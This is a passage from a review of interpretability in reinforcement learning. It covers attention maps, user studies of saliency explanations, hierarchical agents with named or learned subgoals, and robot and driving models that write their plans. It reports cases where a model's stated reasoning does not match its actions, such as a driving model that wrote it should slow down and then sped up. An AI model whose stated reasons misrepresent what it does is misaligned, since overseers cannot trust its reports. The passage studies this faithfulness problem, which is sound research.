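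The criticism's force depends partly on how far information spreads before it reaches the attention mechanism. In the classifiers, the vector for "was" could contain information about "waste" and the rest of the sentence. In the agent of Mott and colleagues, convolutional layers mix mainly neighbouring parts of the image, although the recurrent layer in the vision network can spread information further over successive frames. The bright spot in an alternative map could therefore easily move to the next grid cell, which fits the displaced spots that Pham and Cangelosi found. Moving it across the screen without changing the action would be harder, partly because the read-out also includes 64 position numbers, which would change with the location.

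Different attention weights can still produce the same read-out. Each map has 540 weights, but the read-out has only 184 entries. Keeping all 184 entries fixed, and the weights summing to one, leaves at least 355 independent ways to adjust the weights. In a sharply peaked map, most of these adjustments must be tiny because weights near zero can't fall much further, but a diffuse map can change more. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is especially relevant here, though, because the agent sets all 540 weights with a query of 72 numbers, so it couldn't produce most of these alternatives for a given frame.

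Their test with equal weights has a rough parallel in the work of Mott and colleagues, whose agent played Enduro equally well whether it used queries from memory, fixed queries or no queries. Its attention may really switch from the horizon to an approaching car in that game, but the agent evidently didn't need queries from memory to play as well as it did.

It would be more informative to train an adversary, a second agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man as well as the first and takes the same actions, but whose attention maps are as different as possible from the first agent's. If the adversary's maps no longer covered the corridors ahead, an agent would not need to scan those corridors to play that way. The comparison should cover whole games, because a change of 0.01 in an action's probability is trivial for one frame but can add up over thousands.

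Built-in attention also allows a direct test of influence that a saliency map does not. In the Space Invaders example, an experimenter could leave the bullet where it is, set the attention weight on the bright spot to zero and see whether the ship still dodges. Combined with changes to the game state, this test could show that the information came through that spot and what kind of object triggers the move.

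Jain and Wallace were more hopeful about hard attention, because the selected inputs are responsible for the output by construction. But the car that drove while attending only to noise shows that these inputs can still mislead a viewer.

Recent studies of language models also find that attention can fail to track behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies models told not to use a certain word. When the model was strongly inclined to use the word, its mention in the instruction got 1.1% of the attention if the model failed to avoid it and 1.2% if it succeeded. The words "do not" got 0.6% in both cases. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small experiment with five kinds of intervention. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect received less. Language models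 have many layers and many routes around any one attention weight, so a close match between attention and behaviour would be more surprising in them than in an agent with a single bottleneck.

Other researchers still find attention weights useful if they check them. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a court case. It tests its explanations by removing the sentences that received the most attention and checking whether the prediction changes.

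### Whether maps help people

A faithful map is of little use if people can't learn from it. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) with 124 students, none of whom had studied computer science or taken an AI course. The students watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. One group saw saliency maps, which the researchers described as showing where the AI's eyeballs fall. Another saw "reward bars", which split the future score the agent expected from each action into parts such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only the game.

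At each of 14 decisions, participants first predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions for accuracy.

Participants who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Scores also differed significantly between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps did not reach the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.086).

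Reward bars and saliency maps also seemed to reveal different things. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen reward bars. So had all eight who noticed that the agent's estimates exaggerated the danger of harming its friends. Saliency maps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, since 10 of the 15 who mentioned this had seen the maps. But about half of all participants saw maps, so seven or eight of the 15 would be expected by chance.

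Participants' success at predicting the next move varied greatly from decision to decision, and Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group improved over time. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports a similar result for a Pac-Man agent. People could match object saliency maps to the right game scenes, but the maps helped them predict the agent's actions no more than plain screenshots did.

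Both experiments used post hoc saliency maps, so they don't show how well people would do with built-in attention. Their measures are stricter than the opinions Peng and colleagues collected about HEX-RL, because a prediction or description of the agent can be wrong. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), which borrows parts of its design from a study by Huber and colleagues, also uses such a measure. Participants watch short videos of an agent and rank its priorities, and the researchers compare the rankings with the agent's actual reward priorities. The same method could test whether people infer the right reason for an action from an attention map.

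## Hierarchical policies whose subtasks have names

A viewer of an attention map has to guess what the agent is trying to do. In some hierarchical policies, the higher level gives the lower level a named subtask, such as "Find blue", which an observer can read before the agent starts to carry it out. The name is useful only if the lower level's behaviour matches it.

### An agent that gives itself instructions

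Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that moves coloured blocks in Minecraft. Each task has a two-word name combining a skill and an item, such as "Get blue". The agent learns in stages, starting with a policy that can only find blocks. Each later stage adds a level that can use everything learned so far and learns a new skill.

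Each new level has four parts. The base policy is the whole agent from the previous stage. The instruction policy chooses a two-word task for the base policy to carry out. The augmented flat policy chooses single moves, which lets the agent do things that no combination of old tasks could. The switch policy decides whether to issue an instruction or make a single move.

At time $t$, the agent draws a switch value $e_t$, which is 0 or 1, and an instruction $g'_t$. For a task $g$ and a state $s_t$, the probability of action $a_t$ at level $k$ is

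$$\pi_k(a_t \mid s_t, g) = \pi_{k-1}(a_t \mid s_t, g'_t)^{(1-e_t)}\; \pi_k^{\text{aug}}(a_t \mid s_t, g)^{e_t}$$

Any number to the power of zero is 1, so only one of the two factors affects the result. If $e_t$ is 0, the action comes from the base policy $\pi_{k-1}$, which receives the instruction $g'_t$ in place of the original task. The level above chooses again only after the base policy finishes. If $e_t$ is 1, the action comes from the augmented flat policy, and there is no subtask instruction to read.

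Some orders of subtasks make sense and others don't. An agent has to pick up a block before it can put it down, for example. Shu and colleagues capture this with a "stochastic temporal grammar", which records how often one choice has followed another in successful episodes. The agent multiplies the instruction policy's probabilities by these frequencies:

$$\pi_k^{\text{inst}'}(g'_t) \propto \pi_k^{\text{inst}}(g'_t \mid s_t, g)\; \rho_k(e_t = 0, g'_t \mid e_{t-1}, g'_{t-1}, g)$$

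Here $\rho_k$ is the grammar, and $\propto$ means that the agent rescales the results to sum to one. The grammar adjusts the switch in a similar way.

In a made-up example, an agent stacking blue blocks has just finished "Get blue". The instruction policy gives "Get blue" a probability of 0.5, "Find blue" 0.3 and "Put blue" 0.2. In past successes, the next choice was "Find blue" 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each instruction gives 0.05, 0.24 and 0.02, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives "Find blue" a probability of 0.77. Unlike the networks, the grammar could be read by a person as a table of frequencies. But the grammar also makes the choice of instruction depend partly on what usually comes next, whatever is on the screen.

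### From "Stack blue" to single moves

Shu and colleagues illustrate the agent with the task "Stack blue", which means putting two blue blocks together. The top level's plan is "Get blue", then "Find blue", then "Put blue". The levels below break these steps down further. In the table, each level is named after the skill it was the first to learn.

| Level | Its current task | What it does | Instruction to read? |
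|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | Stack blue | Passes down "Get blue" | Yes |
| Put | Get blue | Passes down "Find blue" | Yes |
| Find | Find blue | Walks up to a blue block, move by move | No |
| Put | Get blue | Turns left | No |
| Stack | Stack blue | Passes down "Find blue" | Yes |
| Find | Find blue | Walks up to a blue block, move by move | No |
| Stack | Stack blue | Passes down "Put blue" | Yes |
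| Put | Put blue | Puts the block down | No |

("Get blue" is complete once the agent is holding the block. The table leaves out levels that only pass on the same instruction.)

The instructions give an observer a good outline of the episode, but they explain a single move only by the subtask it belongs to. For example, an observer can see that "Turn left" was part of "Get blue", but not why getting the block required a left turn. As in other hierarchical agents, the choice of each subtask also goes unexplained.

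### Results in Minecraft

The agent's world has two rooms. Each episode begins with the agent and blocks placed at random in one of them. Each task combines one of four skills (find, get, put and stack) with one of six colours, which gives 24 tasks. The agent receives an image of the view from its position and can make eight moves, such as "move forward" and "pick up". It earns 1 point for completing the task and loses half a point for producing an impossible instruction, such as one to find a block that isn't there. Either event ends the episode.

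At each stage, the agent first practises only old tasks, which teaches the new level to use the base policy. Once it averages more than 0.9 points on them, it practises the new tasks as well. Training updates the switch, the instruction policy and the augmented flat policy in turn, because updating them together was unstable.

On the find and get tasks, the hierarchical agent learned within 22,000 episodes, while a flat policy, which has only one level, was still averaging less than 0.8 points. Shu and colleagues also tried versions of their agent without the grammar, without the alternating updates, and without a separate value estimate for each setting of the switch. These also learned within 22,000 episodes but trailed the full agent, whose lead was larger when training covered all 24 tasks. The flat policy failed to learn the full set of tasks even after four days.

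They then removed the wall between the rooms and tested the agents in the larger space without retraining.

| Agent and room | Find | Get | Put | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, small room | 99.5% | 97.0% | 100% | 95.5% |
| Flat, small room | 98.0% | 96.5% | 100% | – |
| Hierarchical, large room | 72.3% | 64.8% | 100% | 61.3% |
| Flat, large room | 51.5% | 45.0% | 100% | – |

Shu and colleagues attribute the hierarchical agent's advantage in the large room mainly to its ability to repeat an instruction until it succeeds. This repetition should also let an observer see when the agent is having difficulty, because an instruction such as "Find blue" would appear several times in a row.

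The evidence that people can understand the agent is much weaker. Shu and colleagues present sample plans that look sensible, but they ran no user study and so did not measure whether a person who reads the instructions can predict the agent's actions or spot a mistake sooner. Peng and colleagues at least asked people to compare HEX-RL's explanations.

### What ties a name to a behaviour

The name "Find blue" is informative because the base policy earned its reward for that task only by reaching a blue block. If the designers had attached the name "Find red" to the same reward, the agent would have learned the same behaviour, and its plans would mislead readers. The name also keeps its meaning, because training a new level leaves the base policy unchanged, so the behaviour behind "Find blue" can't shift to something more useful to the levels above.

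Training makes a subtask's behaviour match its name only as far as the reward requires. In one experiment, Shu and colleagues trained agents on "Get" tasks in rooms that contained a single block, then tested them in rooms with several. The flat policy's success rate fell to 29%, while the hierarchical agent still succeeded 94% of the time. With only one block in the room, a policy can earn full reward while ignoring the colour in its instruction, and the flat policy had probably learned to do that. "Get blue" would have seemed to describe its behaviour perfectly during training. The hierarchical agent had learned to pass the right colour to a base policy that could already tell colours apart.

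Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, used subtask names that had no meaning for the agent. For each task, a person writes a "policy sketch", a sequence of these names. The sketches for making planks and making sticks, for example, both begin with "get wood". The agent has a separate network for each name. Each network is a kind of option and controls the agent's moves until it chooses a "stop" action. The network for the next name in the sketch then takes over.

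The agent must use the same network for "get wood" in every task whose sketch contains that name. It receives no definition of the name, and it is rewarded for finishing the task, not for getting wood. Replacing "get wood" with an arbitrary symbol in every sketch would not change what it learns. The exact end of a subtask isn't fixed either, so the "get wood" network could also learn to start walking towards the workbench, as long as that suited all the tasks that used it.

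Even so, the networks learned behaviours that worked in new combinations. In a crafting game, the agent completed 89% of its training tasks, compared with 49% for a single network that received the whole sketch as input. Andreas and colleagues then wrote sketches for two tasks that neither agent had practised. The named networks, run in the new order, completed these tasks 77% of the time, compared with 1% for the single network. This is good evidence that a name such as "get wood" had come to represent a reusable behaviour. It also suggests that giving each name its own network ties names to behaviour more firmly than supplying them to a single network as one input among many.

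But a person wrote the readable plan in this experiment, so it can't explain the agent's choice of subtasks. In another experiment, Andreas and colleagues withheld the sketches for the new tasks. The agent learned by reinforcement which named network to run next, so the sequence of names records its own choices. It completed 76% of the tasks.

In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) train both levels of a two-level agent by reinforcement, and the higher level instructs the lower one in whole sentences. The agent pushes objects around in a simulation, and each instruction describes an arrangement of them, such as a red ball with a cyan sphere to its right. After each action, a program checks whether the description has become true, and the lower level earns a reward if it has. When an attempt fails but makes another description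 true, the training method relabels it as a success at that instruction.

Because a program can check every instruction, Jiang and colleagues could count how many the lower level fulfilled in a 100-step episode. It fulfilled an average of 21.5 from its training set and the same number from a randomly chosen test set. In a harder experiment, they kept all instructions with the word "red" in the first half out of the training set and used only those for testing. The average was 20.1 for the training instructions but only 8.1 for the test instructions, compared with about 0.2 for random actions. An instruction was therefore a much less reliable guide to the lower level's behaviour when it combined familiar words in an unfamiliar way.

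An instruction can give a false impression of the agent's aim even when the lower level follows it. Jiang and colleagues reward the higher level only when the final arrangement is right, so it might learn to give an instruction for its side effect, such as pushing a third object out of the way. The agent also replaces each instruction after five moves, whether or not it has been fulfilled, so the instruction may describe something the agent never achieves.

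### Robots that write down their next step

Robot designers have since built similar hierarchies with much larger models. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and words as input and produces a robot's movements. Many of these systems learn by imitation. People operate the robot by remote control, annotators describe what it is doing, and the model learns to produce similar movements when it receives similar words. The annotations then link each name to a behaviour, and training includes no reward for doing what the words describe.

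In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) trained both levels of their system this way. The higher level is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. It turns a request such as "Could you make me a vegetarian sandwich?" into short commands such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". A separate vision-language-action model turns each command into movements. The higher level writes a new command every second, or sooner if the user interrupts.

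Shi and colleagues measured "instruction accuracy" by having an evaluator judge each command without knowing which system had produced it. Their system scored over 40% higher on average than one that used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, as the higher level. GPT-4o sometimes produced nonsense such as "pick up bermuda triangle". But this score measures whether the commands fit the user's request and the scene, not whether the robot's movements match the commands. The evidence about movements comes indirectly from tests in which a human expert typed the commands and the lower level carried them out almost flawlessly.

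Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, use the same model for both levels, again trained by imitation. Given an overall command $\ell$, such as "clean the bedroom", and an observation $o$, the model first writes a subtask $\hat{\ell}$, such as "pick up the pillow". It then produces a short sequence of movements $a$:

$$\pi(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{\ell})\; \pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$$

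The first factor doesn't contain $\ell$, so the overall command can affect the movements only through the written subtask. The same is true of Shu and colleagues' agent, where the base policy receives the instruction instead of the original task. The scene can also affect the movements directly, because $o$ appears in both factors. If only plates are lying around, the robot might pick one up whatever the subtask is, much as the flat policy in Minecraft could ignore colour when there was only one block.

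Black and colleagues measured how often the robot picked up the object a user named and, separately, how often it then put the object in the right place. Both rates rose as they increased the number of homes and other locations in the training data from 3 to 104. The robot improved more slowly on kinds of objects missing from its training data, and it did significantly worse on these objects when web images and text were removed from training. The link between word and behaviour was again weaker for unfamiliar cases.

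*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system with more layers of words. If a user asks a robot to pack a suitcase for London, a planning model can look up the weather and produce a step such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". Before the robot moves, an action model breaks this step down into "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe", and sometimes into single motions such as "move the gripper to the left". Writing out these instructions improved the robot's progress on multi-step tasks. The team also says that people can use them to predict what the robot will do next, but its evidence for this is qualitative.

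### Whether the movements follow the words

A model trained by imitation can write a correct plan and then fail to follow it. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model by imitation to write a plan and then act on it in simulated household tasks. On familiar tasks, all its written plans were correct, and most of the failures came from the movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot took the cream cheese. Wu and colleagues point out that the training doesn't directly reward the model for movements that fulfil its plan.

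Their remedy is to check the robot's movements before it makes them. The model proposes ten sequences of movements, a simulator predicts the result of each, and GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the plan. The robot executes the first sequence that passes. This raised the success rate on familiar tasks by 8%, so a fair number of the original failures were mismatches that a check could catch. The method also helped when the researchers changed the camera's viewpoint and the background, though the robot still succeeded only 45% of the time. All these tests were in simulation, and a physical robot would need some other way to predict the results of its movements.

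The clearest measurements of agreement between a model's text and its actions come from self-driving. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, 2026) studied models that write a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, such as "yield" or "turn right", before producing a path for the car. They took a model trained by imitation and trained it further with reinforcement learning, using different rewards. They then had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge whether the text and the path agreed in about 20,000 new scenes.

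| Training | Manoeuvre fits path | Justification fits path | Passes all five checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60.1% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Reward for an accurate path | 73.6% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 78.3% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Reward for consistency | 82.5% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

(The other three checks compare the description with the scene, the justification with the description, and the manoeuvre with the justification.)

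After training by imitation alone, the stated manoeuvre did not match the car's path in two scenes out of five. Rewarding consistency halved the number of mismatches, but the path error was about 4% higher than with the reward for accuracy alone. The comparison somewhat favours the consistency reward, because that reward came from a smaller model trained to reproduce Gemini's judgements, and Gemini also scored the results. Gemini's judgements of whether the manoeuvre fits the path matched those of the majority of human annotators in 83 of 94 cases.

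A path that matches the model's text may still not depend on it. A model could work out both from the camera image, and the text would then be accurate but have no effect on the decision. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency checks can't exclude this. A direct test would be to change the stated manoeuvre from "keep lane" to "turn right" and see whether the car turns. The success rate of Shu and colleagues' agent on "Find" tasks comes close to such a test, because changing the colour in the instruction changes which block the agent walks to.

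*Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a related test for a robot model that writes several steps of reasoning before each action. The researchers interrupt the reasoning partway, force the model to act immediately, and measure how far this action is from the one it would have chosen after finishing. A large difference means that the rest of the reasoning affects the action. When they allowed no reasoning at all, the difference was notably small. They suggest this is because they built the model from one that acted without reasoning. The test doesn't show whether the reasoning changes the action in the way the words describe.

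A comparison by Black and colleagues also suggests that the written subtask may matter less than it seems. Their full system performed best, followed by a version that wrote no subtasks and received the overall command directly, but had learned from the same data, including the subtask labels. A version trained without the labels did significantly worse. Much of the benefit of the names therefore came from their use in training, and the robot could do most of its work without stating a subtask, though it may still use one when it is stated.

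Foutter and colleagues also tested their driving models on rare dangers, using an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. In one scene, the model trained with the accuracy reward wrote that it should slow down, then sped up. The model trained for consistency changed its path appropriately in 32% of the scenes, but its text also gave the hazard as the reason in only 8%, so a passenger reading the text usually wouldn't have learned why the car reacted. The best comparison model did both in 5% of the scenes, about two scenes fewer, so the experiment can't establish that training for consistency helps with rare dangers.

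## Hierarchical policies that learn their own subgoals

Designers can't always supply a list of named subtasks such as "Find blue", so some agents have to learn their own. The reward then shapes the subtasks, and it usually doesn't favour ones a person would recognise.

### Options learned from reward alone

Much of this work builds on a definition by Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option $\omega$ has three parts:

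$$\omega = (\mathcal{I}_\omega,\; \pi_\omega,\; \beta_\omega)$$

The initiation set $\mathcal{I}_\omega$ contains the situations in which the agent may start the option. The policy $\pi_\omega$ chooses actions while the option is active, and $\beta_\omega(s)$ is the probability that the option stops when the agent reaches situation $s$. For "catch the bus", the initiation set might be any street with a bus stop. The policy would choose actions such as running and waiting, and the stopping probability would stay near zero until the commuter boarded.

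*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) showed how an agent can learn all its options and the higher-level policy together, using only the task's reward. The designer chooses only the number of options. Any option can start in any state, so the method does not use initiation sets.

The agent also has to learn when an option should stop. Suppose it arrives in situation $s$ with option $\omega$ active. Its expected future reward is

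$$U(\omega, s) = \big(1 - \beta_\omega(s)\big)\, Q(s, \omega) + \beta_\omega(s)\, V(s)$$

where $Q(s, \omega)$ is the value of carrying on with the option and $V(s)$ is the average value of the options the higher level might pick instead. The difference $A(s, \omega) = Q(s, \omega) - V(s)$ is called the advantage, and the equation simplifies to $U = Q - \beta A$. Raising the stopping probability therefore lowers the expected reward if the advantage is positive, and raises it if the advantage is negative. Training changes the weights $\vartheta$ that determine $\beta$ in the direction

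$$-\sum_{s,\,\omega} \mu(s, \omega)\, \frac{\partial \beta_{\omega}(s)}{\partial \vartheta}\, A(s, \omega)$$

where $\mu$ measures how often the agent arrives in $s$ with $\omega$ active, counting later visits for less.

Suppose the active option is worth 6 at a doorway, and the higher level is equally likely to pick this option or another one worth 10. The average is 8, so the active option's advantage is −2, and training makes it more likely to stop at the doorway. If the active option is the one worth 10, its advantage is +2, and training makes it less likely to stop there.

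Some of the resulting options looked sensible. In a grid world of four rooms, they tended to stop near the doorways, where a person might also divide the journey. In Seaquest, an agent with two options used one for move sequences that included "up" and the other for those that included "down". An observer could tell which way the submarine was likely to go, but not whether it was surfacing for air or avoiding an enemy.

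### How options collapse

According to *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017), such options degenerate when the agent changes option at every step or when a single option solves the whole task.

The stopping rule encourages constant switching. As the agent improves, the higher level nearly always picks the best option, so in the doorway example the average value rises from 8 to almost 10. The best option's advantage is then close to zero, and every other option's is negative. Any error that makes another option look slightly better raises the stopping probabilities, and hardly anything lowers them. The agent also loses nothing by switching, because a policy that makes a new decision at every step can be optimal. Bacon and colleagues observed that their own agent's options became shorter.

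A single option can take over because each option's policy is an ordinary policy that can learn the entire task. In one example from the four-rooms world in *Attention Option-Critic* (Chunduru and Precup, 2022), an agent with four options used one of them 88% of the time and another 12%, and never used the other two.

Both kinds of collapse make the hierarchy useless as a guide to the agent's aims. If one option does everything, the record is "option 1" from beginning to end. If the option changes at every step, the record has one entry for every action. The agent may play just as well in either case, so the collapse can't be reliably detected from the score.

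### Charging for each switch

Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinkage by adding 0.01 to the advantage in the stopping rule, so that an option almost as good as the best one would continue. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) developed this into a "deliberation cost", a penalty $\eta$ each time the agent switches options, because choosing an option takes computation while following one takes almost none. In the stopping rule, the advantage $A$ becomes $A + \eta$.

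A longer option spreads the penalty over more steps. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at each step, the average penalty per step is $(1 - \gamma\kappa)\eta$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.9$, this is about $0.11\eta$, compared with $\eta$ for an option that always stops after one step.

Without the charge, stopping probabilities in Harb and colleagues' Atari agents quickly rose to 100%. With it, they fell. In the maze game Amidar, the agent kept the same option along whole stretches of corridor and changed it at certain intersections, where it had to decide which way to go. Scores improved too, up to a point:

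| Switching cost $\eta$ | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

These figures come from a version whose stopping rule counts only the immediate penalty. A version that also counts expected future penalties gave erratic results, scoring 700 on Asterix with a penalty of 0.01 and 8,700 with a penalty of 0.025.

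Harb and colleagues argue that longer options are easier to interpret because they compress the agent's behaviour into fewer decisions. That is reasonable, but their evidence is a picture of the agent's path in a single game, and a long option may have no recognisable purpose. The switching penalty $\eta$ also doesn't prevent the other kind of collapse. If $\eta$ is larger than any difference in value between the options, $A + \eta$ is always positive, and training favours never switching.

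The right charge also depends on the size of the rewards in each game, so designers have to tune it. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed charge with one that the agent learns for each situation and option. The termination critic, which *When Do Options Help?* (2026) lists as another remedy alongside the deliberation cost, changes what the stopping rule optimises. Chunduru and Precup explain that it favours options that end in predictable places.

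### Giving each option its own attention

Someone leaving the house looks at their coat while putting it on, and then at the door. Chunduru and Precup use this example to motivate Attention Option-Critic, in which each option has its own attention over the input. Option $\omega$ receives

$$o_\omega = h_\omega(s) \odot s$$

where $s$ is the observation, $h_\omega(s)$ is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The option's policy, value and stopping probability all depend on this masked input. Training adjusts the masks to increase reward, but also penalises similarity between different options' masks. In the four-rooms world, another penalty discourages a mask from changing abruptly along the agent's path, which makes options last longer.

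In that world the observation is the agent's current cell, so each option's mask shows where that option applies. In Chunduru and Precup's example, the agent used its four options 20%, 34%, 8% and 38% of the time. Each option stayed in roughly the same area when the researchers moved the goal or blocked a doorway. Ordinary option-critic kept changing its options even after its performance had levelled off, so an observer who had worked out what one option did would soon have had to work it out again.

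The separation was incomplete. Averaged over ten runs, one option clearly dominated the attention in 68% of the cells, and two options usually competed in the rest. Chunduru and Precup also report a probability of 0.17 that an option runs where its own attention is below 0.01, and they take this as a sign that attention and use largely agree. But if the figure covers all cases of such low attention, picking among the four options at random would give 0.25, which is not much higher. A low weight also doesn't hide a cell completely, as with the agent of Nikulin and colleagues.

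In one example with eight options, the agent used two of them 70% of the time and never used one of the others. Some runs failed to learn in the time allowed. The researchers had not retuned the penalties for eight options, so better settings might help. They had chosen the four-option settings partly because these gave the most diverse masks.

The Atari experiments used two options and tried the masks at two points in the network. Masks over the high-level features led to slightly better final scores than option-critic. In Seaquest, one option seemed to concentrate on fish and divers in the middle of the screen and the other on the oxygen gauge and the edges, but this description is a guess because the features have no human-readable meaning. Masks over the pixels were much easier to read. In Asterix, one option specialised in the upper half of the screen and the other in the lower half.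 But these masks needed more tuning and did not improve on option-critic's score. Even the clearest mask does not reveal an option's goal, only where the option applies and what it can use.

### A manager that sets directions

The feudal networks of Vezhnevets and colleagues replace the numbered options with explicit goals. A network called the manager turns each observation into a list of numbers, the latent state $s_t$, and outputs a goal $g_t$, which is a direction in the space of such states. A second network, the worker, chooses the actions. It receives an extra reward for moving the latent state in the manager's direction:

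$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\big(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the state has moved exactly in the goal's direction, 0 if it has moved at right angles to it, and −1 if it has moved in the opposite direction. For example, if the goal is (0, 1) and the state has changed by (3, 4), the cosine is 0.8. The sum covers the last $c = 10$ steps.

The manager learns from the task's reward which directions lead to good results. Vezhnevets and colleagues block the training signal from the worker's actions back to the manager. They argue that with this signal, the goals would become ordinary internal variables with no meaning of their own. A version trained with the signal also scored significantly worse.

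These goals have a precise meaning only as directions in the latent space, which people can't read, so Vezhnevets and colleagues interpreted them afterwards. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, they searched later frames for the one closest to each goal's direction. Certain frames came up often, including ones at a ladder and at the key that gives the first reward. This post hoc explanation depends on later frames, so an observer can't use it while the agent is playing. The search also returns a best match even when no frame matches well, so the evidence is how often the same frames recur.

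In each episode of a Seaquest experiment, the worker received one unchanging goal taken from a recorded game. Different goals sent the submarine to different areas, and one made it swim up for air. This is stronger evidence because it comes from changing the goal and observing the effect. A goal may still explain only part of an action, because the worker also receives the task's reward and can pursue points unrelated to the manager's direction. The worker performed worse without that reward.

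### Goals decoded into pictures

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes Director, an agent whose latent goals a person can view as images. Its world model compresses what the agent has observed into 1,024 numbers. The model learns to reconstruct the original frame from those numbers, so it includes an image decoder.

Every eight steps, the manager makes eight choices with eight alternatives each, which allows about 17 million combinations. A second decoder expands the result into a goal of 1,024 numbers, which would be difficult for the manager to choose directly. The worker earns more reward the more closely the world model's state resembles that goal. In the standard version it receives no task reward, which ties its behaviour to the goals more firmly than in feudal networks.

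Director learned to steer a simulated four-legged robot through four mazes using the robot's own camera. A comparable agent without a hierarchy solved only the smallest maze. The decoded goals showed first a coloured wall in the middle of the maze, then the reward object, then the wall behind it. In Crafter, a survival game, the goals showed higher counts of wood and stone in the inventory and, as night fell, a small cave or island to hide in.

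The worker receives the goal as 1,024 numbers and does not receive the image. The goal is therefore part of the agent's design, while the image is a translation for human viewers that can go wrong in several ways.

A still image of a goal can't show some information, such as speed. For a simulated walking robot, the image showed a body leaning forward with both feet off the ground. Hafner and colleagues think the goal vector probably also specified a high forward speed, which may have been the most important part.

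The decoded image can also include irrelevant details. In one maze task, the worker reached the right objects whatever wall texture the image showed. The reward formula allows a goal to leave out part of the state by setting the corresponding numbers to zero, but the decoder has to fill the whole frame, so it draws something for the omitted part too. Hafner and colleagues suggest that a later version could use masks to specify only the relevant parts of a goal.

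A goal also doesn't have to correspond to a situation that could exist. The image decoder learned from states that the agent had encountered, but the manager can choose a combination that matches none of them. The decoder may then produce a plausible scene with an object that the goal doesn't specify. One could check by changing one element of a goal, such as the wood count, and seeing whether the worker's behaviour changes accordingly.

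A viewer may still learn little about the agent's plan from an accurate image. In Pong, the manager's goal was a screen with a higher score. In another maze task, it was the animation that plays after the agent collects the reward, so a viewer unfamiliar with the game might not realise that the agent was heading for an object. In the four-legged robot's maze, the worker learned to reach more distant goals as training went on, so the manager set fewer intermediate ones and the pictures became a less detailed guide to the plan.

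Newer systems still use latent subgoals. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a model that predicts far ahead supplies targets for one that plans the next few movements. Given one image of the desired result, a real robot arm picked up an object and put it in place 70% of the time, compared with 0% when it planned at only one level.

### Useful without being meaningful

A hierarchy can improve performance without dividing the task in a sensible way. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested why hierarchies help, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate or push blocks. Hierarchical agents did well on these tasks, while agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

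They first trained an ordinary agent alongside a hierarchical one, taking 30% of the ordinary agent's training data from the hierarchical agent's experience. The ordinary agent performed about as well as the hierarchical one on three of the four tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, provided that its training added up rewards over several steps. The hierarchical agent's main contribution was evidently the experience it collected, since an agent without subgoals could learn nearly as much from that experience.

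They then removed the hierarchy. In one method, five ordinary agents all learned the whole task, and every few steps a random draw chose which of them gathered experience. This method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. A record of which agent was active would look just like a record of options, but it would contain no information about aims, because the choice was random.

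Meaningful goals still mattered, however. Another method, which alternated between an agent that pursued the task and one that practised reaching random positions, also matched the hierarchy on three tasks. Nachum and colleagues conclude that agents explore well by aiming for positions rather than moving their joints at random. Their experiments covered only two kinds of hierarchy and a narrow set of tasks, and did not test whether subtasks help an agent learn something new later.

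### Bringing human structure back in

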